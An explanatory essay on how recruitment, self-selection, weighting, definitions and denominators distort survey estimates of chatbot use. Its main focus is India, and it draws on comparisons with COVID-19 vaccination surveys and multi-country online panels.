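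Selection could explain the whole gap, but it would have to be strong. If 49% of the ChatGPT users who saw Khona's invitation used it daily, as in the American sample, daily users would have to be about six times as likely to reply as less frequent users to make up 85% of the respondents. That is a large difference for volunteering alone to produce. But recruiting through LinkedIn had already favoured professionals, who may be more likely than other people to use ChatGPT every day, so a smaller difference in willingness to reply could have been enough.

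### Many countries, similar people

Awan and colleagues recruited in a similar way in late 2025, distributing their survey on Reddit and through professional networks. Their respondents came from 37 countries, and the 79.5% rate of daily use is much closer to Khona's 85% than to Pew's 49%, even though the largest group of respondents came from North America. The similarity does not prove that recruitment caused both high rates, but it means Indian culture is not needed to explain Khona's.

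The sample covers 37 countries, but most respondents came from two regions. Of the 165 people in the main analysis whose region is known, 63 lived in North America and 60 in South Asia, together about three-quarters of the total. Another 29 came from nine European countries, an average of about three per country. The Middle East and Latin America together supplied five. Awan and colleagues warn that East Asia, Africa and Latin America are particularly underrepresented.

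The respondents also came from a narrow range of occupations. Of the 171 with complete background data, 45% were software developers, data specialists or academic researchers, and another 22% were students.

Awan and colleagues also checked whether heavy users were more willing to finish their long questionnaire. They report that 81.4% of those who finished used chatbots daily, compared with 28.7% of those who gave up partway. The real gap is probably much smaller. The 28.7% is 31 daily users out of all 108 people who gave up, but judging from the survey's other totals, only about 42 of the 108 gave complete background information. Of those 42, 74% used chatbots daily. Most of the selection seems to have happened earlier, when the researchers chose where to post the survey and readers decided whether to open it.

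### More prompts than expected

Khona asked each respondent for five prompts, and 39 people supplied them, so there should be at most 195. The analysis covers 238, and the paper does not explain the extra 43. Some respondents may have pasted more than five, or Khona may have split some entries into several prompts, for example where someone had pasted a whole exchange.

The explanation could affect the results based on the prompts, but not the figures for daily use or main purpose, which come from separate questions on the form. If a few enthusiasts supplied most of the extra prompts, their habits count for more than other people's. If Khona split long entries, the mean length of 1,080 characters is too low. The same text divided into 195 prompts would average about 1,320.

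The mean is easily skewed in any case, because people sometimes paste whole documents into ChatGPT. One pasted report of 50,000 characters would raise the average length of the 238 prompts by about 210 characters. The median, the length of the middle prompt, would hardly change, but Khona does not report it.

Khona takes the long prompts as evidence that these users describe their needs in unusual detail, citing an average of 296 characters in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) actually reports an average of 296 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, so the WildChat average is nearer 1,200 characters. The conversion is rough because almost half of WildChat is in other languages, but it removes most or all of the apparent difference.

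The number of prompts per person also affects the finding that 32 of the 39 people asked about more than one area of life, which Khona sees as a sign that people have integrated ChatGPT into their whole lives. Suppose 80% of someone's prompts concern work, and each prompt is independent of the last. The chance that five prompts all concern work is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so this person would count as using ChatGPT in several areas about two times in three. The chance of being counted this way is lower when prompts come in runs on one topic, as they often do, and higher when someone hands over more than five. Khona also categorized the prompts without a second person to check them.

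### What forty people can establish

The prompts are good evidence that certain uses exist. Some respondents told ChatGPT that they lived in Mumbai, or asked for advice "for Indian men". Others gave sums in lakhs (hundreds of thousands) and crores (tens of millions). Some mentioned sendha namak, a rock salt eaten during fasts, and Karva Chauth, a day on which many married Hindu women fast for their husbands. One person described a sore throat and a cough. A developer testing a chatbot for Indian users could reasonably include examples like these straight away.

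Respondents also mentioned people the form did not reach. One wrote that artists in the Hindi belt, the northern states where Hindi is the main language, use ChatGPT to make presentations by themselves. Another defended people who use it for therapy, since therapy in India is expensive. These remarks are second-hand and do not show how common either use is, but a later study might recruit people from both groups.

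Khona goes further and describes the Indian details as strategies for overcoming ChatGPT's poor knowledge of the country. That may be true of some prompts, but people also include local details because the request requires them, as when a Londoner looking for a plumber names the city. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know whether the person had first asked without the detail and received a useless answer. Khona collected individual prompts without the surrounding conversations, so any earlier attempts are missing.

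## A large Facebook survey that missed a known answer

Recruiting many more people than the 40 in Khona's sample might not make the results more accurate. This is hard to test for chatbot use because there is no official count of users. But in 2021, researchers asked people online whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19, and the answers could be checked against government counts. In the United States, a survey with 250,000 responses a week was much less accurate than one with about 1,000.

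### Three surveys and an official count

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose. All three collected answers online and aimed to describe all US adults, but they found respondents in different ways:

| Survey | Recruitment | Typical size | Error in mid-May 2021 |
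|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations in Facebook's News Feed | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to households on the Census Bureau's address file | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Online panel recruited by post from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The survey by Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, was more careful than most online polls. According to *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (2020), Facebook invited a new random sample of its active adult users every day. But people without Facebook could not be invited, and most people who were invited ignored the invitation. The Census Bureau could contact only the 81% of households for which it had a phone number or email address. Ipsos, by contrast, gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at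 home.

The usual margin of error for a Delphi–Facebook estimate was only about a quarter of a percentage point, so it did not reveal the problem. The Axios–Ipsos margins were much wider and included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Official counts can also be wrong, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the comparison assuming the counts were off by 5% in either direction. The Delphi–Facebook error was still at least 14 percentage points.

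Surveys that did not recruit through Facebook can have errors of similar size. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checks 34 German surveys against official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. The median error was 9.8 percentage points. The error was too large to attribute to chance in 29 of the surveys, and 24 of those 29 overestimated the rate.

### Why weighting did not remove the error

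Delphi–Facebook's weights made its sample resemble the adult population in age, sex and state, but did not adjust for education or race. After weighting, the share of people without a college degree was still nearly 20 percentage points too low, and the share of white adults was 8 points too high. In all three surveys, people without a four-year degree were less likely to have had the vaccine, so including too few of them raised the estimate of vaccine uptake.

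Most of the imbalance in education seems to have come from self-selection among Facebook users. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* that 61% of American adults and 56% of American Facebook users had been to college, compared with 80% of survey respondents.

Adding education and race to the weights would probably have reduced the error without removing it. Household Pulse weighted on both and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Even among people of the same age, sex, race and education, vaccinated people must have been more willing to answer, or some people must have wrongly said they were vaccinated. Politics may partly explain this, since other research has linked party loyalty to both vaccination and answering surveys. Axios–Ipsos weighted on party in six of its waves,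 but its sample had roughly the right mix of education before any weighting, and Bradley and colleagues attribute its accuracy mainly to how it recruited people.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for the error in a sample's average. Give each person in the population a value *R*, which is 1 if they took part and 0 if they did not, and a value *Y* for their answer, such as 1 for a chatbot user and 0 for a non-user. If *f* is the share of the population that took part, the sample's average is the population average of *R* × *Y*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average of *Y* gives:

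error = (average of *RY* − *f* × average of *Y*) ÷ *f*

The part in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*. Bethlehem's formula for self-selection has the same form, but it uses each person's chance of taking part, whereas Meng uses who actually did. A covariance equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, which measure how widely each quantity is spread. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of *Y* and simplifying gives:

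error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The error therefore depends on how strongly people's answers are related to whether they took part, what share of the population took part, and how much the answers vary.

Suppose half of a population of 1,000,000 use chatbots, so σ is 0.5, and 1,000 people answer a survey, so *f* is 0.001. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √999 × 0.5, or about 0.079. The survey estimate is then about 58%, and its usual 95% interval, about 55% to 61%, does not include the true 50%.

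When only one person in a thousand takes part, no correlation can be large, so a correlation of 0.005 is less negligible than it sounds. In this example, ρ would have been only 0.032 even if every respondent had been a user. The sample contains 579 users and 421 non-users, so users were about 1.4 times as likely to take part.

Meng also calculates the size of the simple random sample that would have the same typical error. For a random sample of *n* people, that error is about σ/√*n*. Setting 0.5/√*n* equal to 0.079 gives *n* = 40, so the 1,000 respondents are about as accurate as 40 people drawn at random. The same calculation gives a sample of about 9 for Delphi–Facebook's 17-point error, and Bradley and colleagues estimate that the equivalent sample was already below 10 in April. Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for telling pollsters that one intended to vote for Donald Trump in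 2016. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people drawn at random.

Sending more invitations does not reduce the error if chatbot users remain 1.4 times as likely to accept. Because (1 − *f*)/*f* falls as *f* rises, a survey of 10,000 people in the same population would be off by only 2.5 points if ρ stayed at 0.005. But if the larger sample comes only from more invitations, ρ rises to about 0.016 and the error stays at 8 points. To reduce it, researchers have to recruit in a way that weakens the link between chatbot use and taking part.

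### What a biased survey can still measure

The people who ran the Facebook survey accept that it overestimated vaccination. But *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a reply to an earlier draft of the Nature paper, argues that the survey did what they had designed it to do, which was to detect sudden local rises in illness. That requires many respondents in each area, and a bias that changes slowly does not hide a sudden rise.

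They also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate. In late March, the states had similar rates and the survey ranked them poorly, but a random sample would still have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By summer, it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. This is a strong reason not to apply the "worth fewer than 10 people" figure to the whole survey. The figure describes only the estimate of the national rate, and 10 people are too few to rank 50 states.

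The case for using such a survey to measure growth is weaker. Reinhart and Tibshirani describe a population of two equal groups, one of which is four times as likely as the other to answer and twice as likely to be vaccinated. The survey's estimate is then always 1.2 times the true vaccination rate. The error is 3 points when the true rate is 15% and 12 points when it reaches 60%, although nobody's willingness to answer has changed. If chatbot use spread in the same pattern, the survey would correctly show it rising, but by 54 points instead of 45.

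Some of the 17 points may not be due to sampling. Delphi–Facebook asked people whether they had had a vaccination. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. People embarrassed to be unvaccinated could still say yes there by mentioning a relative. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility, since nobody had tried both questions on the same population. In the identity, Meng assumes that people answer truthfully. If they don't, a ρ calculated from the total error also includes the effect of their false answers.

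### A survey of 23,218 students

People willing to answer questions online are probably more likely to use chatbots, because both require a device, an internet connection and some ease with typing. If so, ρ is positive and online surveys tend to overstate adoption.

Ravšelj, Keržič and colleagues (2025), in *Higher education students' perceptions of ChatGPT*, surveyed 23,218 students in 109 countries and territories between October 2023 and February 2024. They and their international partners promoted the online questionnaire in classrooms and through university communication systems, and they call their sample a convenience sample. They wrote the questionnaire in English and had it translated into Italian, Spanish, Turkish, Japanese, Arabic and Hebrew, so a student in Brazil or Indonesia had to answer in a foreign language.

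The sample is less global than the number of countries makes it sound. Ecuador, Spain, Mexico and Italy each supplied more than 1,000 students, while 72 countries supplied fewer than 200 each. China, India and the United States have the most students in the world, but none supplied more than 500. Only 140 respondents, or 0.6%, were in low-income countries.

Of those who answered, 71% had used ChatGPT. If users were twice as likely as non-users to respond, the true rate among the students who saw the invitation would be 55%, because halving the number of users leaves 35.5 for every 29 non-users. If users were one and a half times as likely to respond, it would be 62%. Ravšelj and colleagues do not report how many students saw the survey, and a response rate alone would not show which of these figures is closest to the truth.

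Giving the two sexes equal weight would barely change the share who had used ChatGPT, raising it from 71% to 72%. Women made up 59% of the sample and 68% of the non-users, which implies that about 66% of women and 78% of men had used it.

*A multinational study on the factors influencing university students' attitudes* (Abdaljaleel, Barakat and colleagues, 2024), a survey in five Arab countries, reports that 52.6% of students who had heard of ChatGPT had used it. Fewer than half had heard of it, so users made up 25% of all students surveyed (551 of 2,240). The gap between 25% and 71% may reflect differences in country, date and recruitment, and there is no way to separate these.

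Ravšelj and colleagues put their questions about ChatGPT only to students who had used it, so the 29% who often used it for brainstorming are 29% of users, or about 21% of all respondents. The paper also reports the highest usage among rural students but concludes that urban students generally use ChatGPT more. Excluding non-users may explain this apparent contradiction. Non-users were somewhat less likely than the whole sample to live in cities, so rural students may be less likely to have tried ChatGPT, while those who have tried it use it more often.

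Later studies have also left out non-users. *ChatGPT and higher education in Latin America* included only students who had used ChatGPT. It covered six countries, but nearly half of its 2,579 students were in Ecuador.

### Recruiting through Facebook advertisements

Facebook advertisements are a cheap way to reach people outside universities, including in countries with few online panels. *Online Surveys and Digital Demography in the Developing World* (2019) describes a pilot survey in Kenya that cost $1,130, including payments to respondents. The researchers recruited 1,190 people and kept 957 after removing duplicates and people who had rushed, which works out to about $1.20 per person kept. *Misinformation, Believability, and Vaccine Acceptance Over 40 Countries* (2021) describes a survey that gathered 18,407 complete responses for $8,550. The researchers estimate that the same survey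 on Prolific would have cost about five times as much and mostly reached people in rich countries.

Recruiting through Facebook advertisements produces a convenience sample and gives researchers less control than the invitations in the Delphi–Facebook survey did. They choose the country, age group and language, but Facebook's advertising system determines which eligible users see the advertisement, and those users decide whether to click.

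Researchers can partly compensate with quotas, which set a target number of respondents for each group. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* explains that the researchers in the 40-country survey ran separate advertisements for four age groups in each country. This stops the groups that respond most readily from filling the whole sample. The method works only if Facebook classifies its users correctly, which it seems to do well in rich countries. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022) cites a survey in seven European countries and the United States in which between 86% and 93% of respondents' answers matched Facebook's records of their sex, age and region. It adds that selection bias remains even when the targeting is accurate.

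Quotas on age and sex don't correct for excluding people who cannot read the questionnaire. The 40-country survey was available only in English, Portuguese, Spanish, French and Arabic. In Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* included only people who could read English. A survey with that requirement could meet every age quota and still miss most of the people who would use a chatbot in Hausa or Zulu.

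Recruiting through Facebook can produce large errors even when invitations are random, as happened in India. Yang and colleagues compared the Indian version of the Delphi–Facebook survey, which had about 25,000 responses a week, with a telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week. Between May and September 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points and the telephone survey by 14. Only about 40% of Indian adults were active on Facebook, compared with 87% of Americans.

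Weighting left the Indian sample far from the population:

| Share of adults who are | Facebook sample, unweighted | Facebook sample, weighted | 2011 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 84% | 66% | 52% |
| College-educated | 74% | 74% | 13% |
| Urban | 73% | 75% | 31% |

The weights did not account for education or whether people lived in a city. They accounted for sex, but men still made up two-thirds of the weighted sample. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because Facebook calculated the weights from users' profiles, while the table uses respondents' own answers. Indians often share phones and accounts, and some give a false sex on their profiles.

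Facebook's information on education looks even less reliable. Its advertising tools classed 76% of Indian users as college-educated. If 40% of adults were on Facebook, that would make at least 30% of all Indian adults college-educated, more than twice the share in the 2011 census. Education has probably not expanded that much since then. The tools may define college more broadly than the census does, or people may exaggerate their education on their profiles. A chatbot researcher who used these categories to fill a quota for less educated Indians could recruit the wrong people.

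Some researchers recruit a separate offline group, as Rutgers University did for rural Indians. Researchers can also ask people who are online about people who are not. *Using an online sample to learn about an offline population* (2019) asked random samples of Facebook users in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia, Britain and the United States about people they had shared meals or conversations with. A chatbot survey could ask whether those people use ChatGPT. This would cover some offline people, but not those who have no contact with Facebook users. Respondents also may not know what their relatives do on their phones.

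### When weighting works

For chatbot adoption, Bethlehem's condition for weighting means that respondents and non-respondents in each group must be equally likely to use chatbots. Suppose that 20% of a country's adults are graduates, that 80% of graduates and 30% of other adults use chatbots, and that graduates are five times as likely to answer a survey. The table shows what the survey finds if chatbot use makes no further difference to who answers, and what it finds if users in each group are twice as likely to answer as non-users:

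| | True share using chatbots | Survey result if use makes no difference | Survey result if users answer twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Other adults | 30% | 30% | 46% |
| Everyone, unweighted | 40% | 58% | 70% |
| Everyone, weighted by education | 40% | 40% | 55% |

In the first case, weighting removes the whole error. In the second, it cuts the error from 30 points to 15, but the weighted sample looks representative because it has the right share of graduates.

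Choosing better weighting traits can help. A useful trait must be related both to answering the survey and to using chatbots, and researchers need to know how common it is in the population. How often people go online may be a better choice than sex because it probably affects both. But a survey of Facebook users leaves out everyone who never goes online.

Researchers cannot check the condition from the survey alone. Meng points out that everyone in a sample took part, so the sample contains no direct information about how taking part is related to the answers. But researchers can include some questions whose answers are known from official statistics. Reinhart and Tibshirani describe researchers who, before using the Facebook survey's data on schools, compared the data with school district records and found good agreement.

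A survey that passes such a check on one question can still be inaccurate on another. In the Indian telephone survey, the weighted sample closely matched the census on age, sex, education and the share of people living in cities, but it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points.

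## Why estimates of chatbot use in India differ so widely

Indian surveys published in 2025 and 2026 give figures for chatbot use from 31% to 86%. The surveys differ in whom they covered, what they counted as use, when people answered and who agreed to take part. There is no official count of chatbot use like the one for vaccinations, so researchers can only compare the surveys with one another.

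### Four surveys side by side

*China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that 86% of online adults in India use AI tools. *61% internet users in India consumed short-video content in 2025* (Manifest Media, 2026) describes a much larger survey by the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) and the market research company Kantar, in which 44% of internet users had used some AI feature. *75% of Indians desire a daily growth collaborator* (Khosla and Gupta, 2025) reports that 31% of people in another Kantar survey, run for Google, had tried a generative AI tool. But *Insights into Bharat's AI Generation* (Head Held High Foundation, 2026) surveyed 3,005 young people, mostly in small towns and semi-rural areas, and found that 86% had used ChatGPT.

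| Survey | Population | Recruitment | What counts as use | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | Online adults | Not stated | Currently uses AI tools | 2026 | 86% |
| IAMAI–Kantar | Internet users | Random households, in person | Has used an AI feature, such as voice search, image search, a chatbot or a filter | 2025 | 44% |
| Google–Kantar | People aged 18–44 in better-off households in 18 cities | Random households, in person | Has tried a generative AI tool | November 2024 to January 2025 | 31% |
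| Head Held High Foundation | People aged 18–29, mostly in small towns | Not stated | Has used ChatGPT | Published in 2026 | 86% |

According to IAMAI and Kantar's *Internet in India 2024*, interviewers visit randomly selected households in towns and villages, and anyone who has gone online in the past month counts as an active internet user. The 2025 edition covered more than 87,000 people in over 400 towns and 1,000 villages.

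For Google, Kantar interviewed 5,133 people at home in seven metropolitan cities and eleven smaller ones. All were in socioeconomic classes A and B, the top groups on the scale Indian market researchers use. Google calls them "Indians" in its headline and explains in a footnote whom the word covers. YouGov's *India web search and AI report 2026* (2026) uses both "urban Indians" and "Indian adults" for the same group of about 1,000 respondents. Free Press Journal's *GenAI Adoption In India Soars To 62%, Awareness At 94%* (2026), about a survey by the consultancy BCG, identifies the population only by country in its headline.

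S&P Global, Google and the Head Held High Foundation do not state the language of their questionnaires, and neither does the 2024 IAMAI–Kantar report. The language could matter because, according to the IAMAI–Kantar report, 57% of urban internet users prefer content in Indian languages to content in English.

### From internet users to everyone

People who are offline presumably use almost no AI features, so the national rate is roughly the rate among internet users multiplied by the share of people who are online. IAMAI and Kantar count 958 million internet users, and 44% of them, or about 422 million people, use AI features. India has about 1.46 billion people, so the national rate is about 29% if the sample represents internet users.

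The 29% estimate divides a count of users from one source by a population total from another. IAMAI and Kantar also count 579 million people who are not active internet users, which implies a population of 1.54 billion and a national rate of 27%. NCAER (2026), an Indian economic research institute, puts the number of internet users at more than 1.03 billion. If 44% of them used AI features, the national rate would be 31%, based on a population of 1.46 billion. The choice of totals changes the estimate by about four percentage points, while mistaking a share of internet users for a share of all Indians adds about 15.

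The population total also includes children under 15, who make up about a quarter of Indians. Even if all 422 million people were 15 or older, the rate for that age group would be just under 40%.

The same conversion lowers S&P Global's figure to about 53%, assuming that 62% of adults are online, the share that IAMAI and Kantar report for the whole population. But one survey's estimate is still about twice the other's, because both original figures were shares of people who are online.

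Kantar's result for Google cannot be converted into a national rate in this way because the survey included no one from villages, poorer households or older age groups.

Estimates of chatbot use depend on the denominator. Central Square Foundation's *Bharat Survey for EdTech 2025* (2026) reports that 35% of children who use educational technology use generative AI for learning. The survey drew a random sample of 12,500 children from households in ten states, and 63% of them used educational technology, a category that includes watching lessons on YouTube. About 22% of all the children surveyed therefore used generative AI for learning. The denominator can also change a country's ranking. India is second in total use of the chatbot Claude but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to its developer, Anthropic.

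### What counts as using AI

IAMAI and Kantar's 44% figure includes anyone who has searched by voice or used an AI photo filter. The share who used chatbots must be lower, unless many respondents used a chatbot without recognising it as AI. The figure of 29% of the population is likewise closer to an upper limit on chatbot use than an estimate of it.

An earlier definition of AI use produced a far higher number. Agency Reporter's *AI Takes Center Stage in India*, a Kantar press release, states that AI was "touching the lives" of nine in ten Indian internet users in 2023, or 724 million people. Kantar counted personalised recommendations and smart devices as well as image filters. The figure came from the same series of household surveys as the later 44%, so comparing the two without accounting for the change in definition would suggest that India had lost about 300 million AI users in two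 years.

Definition also helps explain the difference between Kantar's two recent surveys. In the IAMAI survey, 57% of internet users aged 15 to 24 and 52% of those aged 25 to 44 had used an AI feature in the past year. In the Google survey, only 31% of people aged 18 to 44 had ever tried generative AI, even though all respondents lived in cities and in better-off households, which should have made the figure higher. The IAMAI survey's broader definition, together with some months of growth, probably accounts for most of the gap.

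In the Head Held High Foundation's survey, the share of respondents who count as AI users depends heavily on the definition. 86% had used ChatGPT, 75% used AI at least weekly and 55% used it almost daily. The foundation classes 17% of respondents as "non-users", but this group includes the 11% of respondents who said they use AI whenever they need it. The rest are the 4% who had tried it once and the 2% who said they were not using it now.

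S&P Global's figure is much higher than IAMAI and Kantar's, and differences in definition cannot explain the gap. S&P Global counted only people who currently use AI tools, while IAMAI and Kantar counted anyone who had ever used voice search or a filter. S&P Global's stricter definition should have made its figure the lower of the two.

### Growth and self-selection

Some of that gap must come from growth, because IAMAI and Kantar surveyed people in 2025 and S&P Global did so in 2026. But a rise of 42 percentage points in about a year would be extraordinary. Even if use had doubled since the Google survey, the rate among better-off city dwellers would be 62%, still 24 points below S&P Global's figure for online adults of every class.

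S&P Global's trend data suggest that its Indian figures were high from the start. The company reports that use nearly doubled in China and South Korea between 2024 and 2026, but does not report the same for India. If use grew more slowly in India, more than 43% of S&P Global's Indian respondents were already using AI in 2024. Around the end of that year, Kantar's interviewers found that 31% of better-off city dwellers had ever tried generative AI.

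The remaining explanation is that AI users were more likely than other internet users to enter S&P Global's sample, either because of how the company recruited people or because of who chose to answer. If 44% of online adults used AI, AI users would have to be about eight times as likely as non-users to be in the sample for the result to reach 86%. If the true share had risen to 60% by 2026, AI users would have to be about four times as likely.

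The respondents' other answers support this explanation. In the survey, 39% of Indian AI users, or about a third of all Indian respondents, said they used AI for coding. Even if only 700 million of India's internet users are adults, a third of them would be more than 230 million people, many times the number of software developers in the country. Either the sample contained far too many technical people or some respondents ticked activities they had never tried, and a paid survey could easily have both problems.

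Without knowing how S&P Global recruited respondents, it is impossible to say how much of the gap came from where respondents were found and how much from their willingness to answer. But self-selection probably explains more of the difference between these two surveys than definition or population does. It is less of a concern in the Kantar surveys, where interviewers went to randomly selected homes, although people can still refuse to open the door or be out at work.

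### Combining an online panel with village interviews

Kiran Garimella at Rutgers University runs a tracker that is meant to combine the speed of an online panel with interviews of people the panel misses. Its April 2026 estimates pool responses from 1,795 working-age adults. Most came from Clickworker, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Interviewers questioned the other 600 or so in person in rural Uttar Pradesh, a large northern state.

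People on Clickworker differ from most Indians. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 557 Indian ChatGPT users there for another study. Of these, 77% were men, and the median age was 25. Many participants across the study's four countries were college students. The tracker does not require people to use ChatGPT, so its respondents may be less unusual. They still need an internet connection and the skills to earn money online.

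Garimella's team weights the pooled sample by age, gender and whether people live in a city or a village. Weighting by city or village alone can change the estimate considerably. Suppose, using invented rates, that 90% of 1,200 online respondents and 20% of 600 interviewed villagers use generative AI. The unweighted pooled rate is 67%. If every online respondent lives in a city, weighting villagers to their 69% share of the population in the 2011 census lowers the rate to 42%.

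But some online respondents probably live in villages. If 300 of them do, the same answers give a weighted rate of 58% instead of 42%. Weighting by place of residence treats a villager who works on Clickworker the same as one who has never been online. The 300 then make up a third of the rural sample, though people like them are a far smaller share of actual villagers.

The interviews took place only in villages, so city residents who were not on Clickworker, such as a domestic worker in Delhi, had no chance of taking part. The team says the village interviews correct the panel's excess of educated and urban people, but the weighting does not adjust for education.

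The team is probably right to call its estimates upper bounds, because people who take part online are more likely to use generative AI. But the choice of Uttar Pradesh may have lowered the estimates, because villagers in other states may use chatbots more than those the team interviewed. In 2024, 46% of people in Uttar Pradesh were online, compared with 58% in India as a whole and 72% in Kerala, according to IAMAI and Kantar.

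The village interviews happened only once, so the tracker's graph of change over time includes only people on Clickworker, while the pooled figure combines both groups. A rise in the graph therefore doesn't show whether use is also rising in villages.

Many polls include no offline people. In early 2025, the research company Public First surveyed 1,132 online adults in India and weighted them to national proportions by age, gender, state and education. Weighting by education is useful, but the company acknowledges that its sample excludes offline adults.

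### Does living in a city matter most?

Rediff (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that ten big cities account for about half of India's AI users, far more than their share of the population. Even so, living in a city may not be the main difference between users and non-users.

In the Head Held High Foundation's survey, 86% of the mostly small-town respondents had used ChatGPT, while in Kantar's survey for Google, 31% of better-off city dwellers had tried any generative AI. The gap may partly reflect who was surveyed and when. The small-town respondents were younger. Half were 18 to 21, 59% were students, and 78% had completed at least the twelfth and final year of school. They also answered at least several months later, when more people had tried chatbots.

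The foundation does not say how it found its respondents. It runs programmes for young people, and its partners in the study included CL Educate, a test preparation company. If it recruited through such contacts, it would have reached people already looking for help with exams and jobs, for which chatbots are useful. At least 13% of the respondents lived in Hyderabad, Lucknow, Kolkata or Surat, all among India's largest cities. The survey shows that some young people outside big cities use ChatGPT heavily, but the foundation does not publish results by location, so they cannot be compared with their urban peers.

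Surveys that reached both groups in the same way are more informative. Central Square Foundation allows a comparison of the gap between city and village with the gap between older and younger schoolchildren:

| Share of children who | Urban | Rural | Grades 9–12 | Grades 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have access to a smartphone | 78% | 69% | 81% | 67% |
| Know of educational technology | 87% | 77% | 94% | 68% |
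| Have heard of generative AI, among those who use educational technology | 53% | 42% | 60% | 36% |

Awareness differs more by school grade than by location in every row. For generative AI, the gap is 24 percentage points between the oldest and youngest groups and 11 between city and village. Children in higher grades are both older and better educated, so the figures cannot separate age from schooling. They also measure awareness rather than use, and differences between teenagers and small children may not hold among adults.

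Smartphone ownership figures suggest that living in a rural or urban area matters less for young adults than for older ones. In a government survey summarised in *85.5 per cent of households in India possessed at least one smartphone*, 95.5% of rural phone owners aged 15 to 29 had a smartphone, compared with 97.6% of urban ones. Among all phone owners aged 15 and over, the gap was about ten percentage points for both men and women. India's Press Information Bureau reports that 97.1% of people aged 15 to 29 had used a mobile phone in the previous three months.

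In 2024, 24% of rural internet users in India went online through someone else's phone, compared with 15% in cities, according to IAMAI and Kantar. Three-quarters of the rural users who did so were under 19. A student who can borrow a brother's phone for an hour may have tried ChatGPT but be unable to use it every day.

Schooling does not guarantee use either. Central Square Foundation also surveyed a random sample of 2,500 teachers, 98% of whom had a smartphone at home. About 44% of the teachers used generative AI for their school work. Some of the others may have used it for other purposes, but the small-town figure of 86% still seems high for educated people in general, possibly because the respondents were young, were students, or were recruited in a way that raised it.

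Differences in age and schooling could also be enough to produce a gap in chatbot use between cities and villages. Suppose that everywhere in India, 70% of young, educated people and 15% of everyone else use chatbots. If the first group makes up half of a city's adults but 15% of a village's, the rates are about 43% in the city and 23% in the village, even though location itself has no effect on use. A researcher who fills a rural quota with college students would find a rate close to 70%, because the sample would leave out the other 85% of the village's adults.

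## How online panels change the ranking of countries

An inflated estimate for India is more misleading when someone compares India with other countries. In autumn 2025, a survey for Google found that 84% of Nigerians and 83% of Indians had used generative AI in the past year, compared with 40% of Americans. The respondents in Nigeria and India had volunteered to answer surveys online, but *Paradoxically, Americans use AI less often than people in Nigeria and India*, a report on the survey by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, accepted the ranking as accurate. The three countries ranked in a very different order when Pew asked samples designed to represent all adults whether they had heard of AI.

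### Surveys of people on online panels

For the *Google / Ipsos Multi-Country AI Survey 2026*, the polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries. Outside the United States, it used its own panels, other companies' panels and "river sampling", which invites people while they are browsing the web. Ipsos writes that this approach "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense". It set targets for the number of respondents in each demographic group, then weighted the answers by gender, age, region and, where it had the data, education.

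For the United States, Ipsos used a panel that it recruits from random addresses. The United States had the lowest figure and was the only country where people could not volunteer to join the panel. An American volunteer sample would probably have given a higher figure, since more than 95% of the Americans whom Zhou and colleagues surveyed on Prolific had used a chatbot.

Google nonetheless presents the combined results as the views of "the global public". The combined figure is an unweighted average of the 21 countries, so Ireland counts as much as India.

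Ipsos also runs its own yearly survey, the AI Monitor. In March and April 2026, it surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries. *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents in India agreed with the statement in the title, compared with 34% in the United States and 26% in Canada. The title refers to "Indians" and much of the text to "urban Indians", but the head of Ipsos India says at the end that the views are those of a "higher socio economic class".

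In its separate India report on the AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) specifies that all 1,000 Indian respondents belonged to NCCS A. This is the top class in a system that Indian market researchers use to sort households by the main earner's education and by possessions such as cars and refrigerators. Ipsos was therefore comparing well-off Indians with a much broader range of Americans. To find out whether Indians are more enthusiastic, it would need to interview poorer Indians too, or compare its respondents with equally well-off Americans.

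A third online-panel study, by Melbourne Business School and the consultancy KPMG, found a similar pattern. Its *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies use AI more than people in advanced ones, most clearly in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that more than 80% of employees in the same six countries use AI at work regularly or semi-regularly, compared with 58% worldwide. The identical list of countries suggests that both reports draw on the same study, so they are not independent confirmation.

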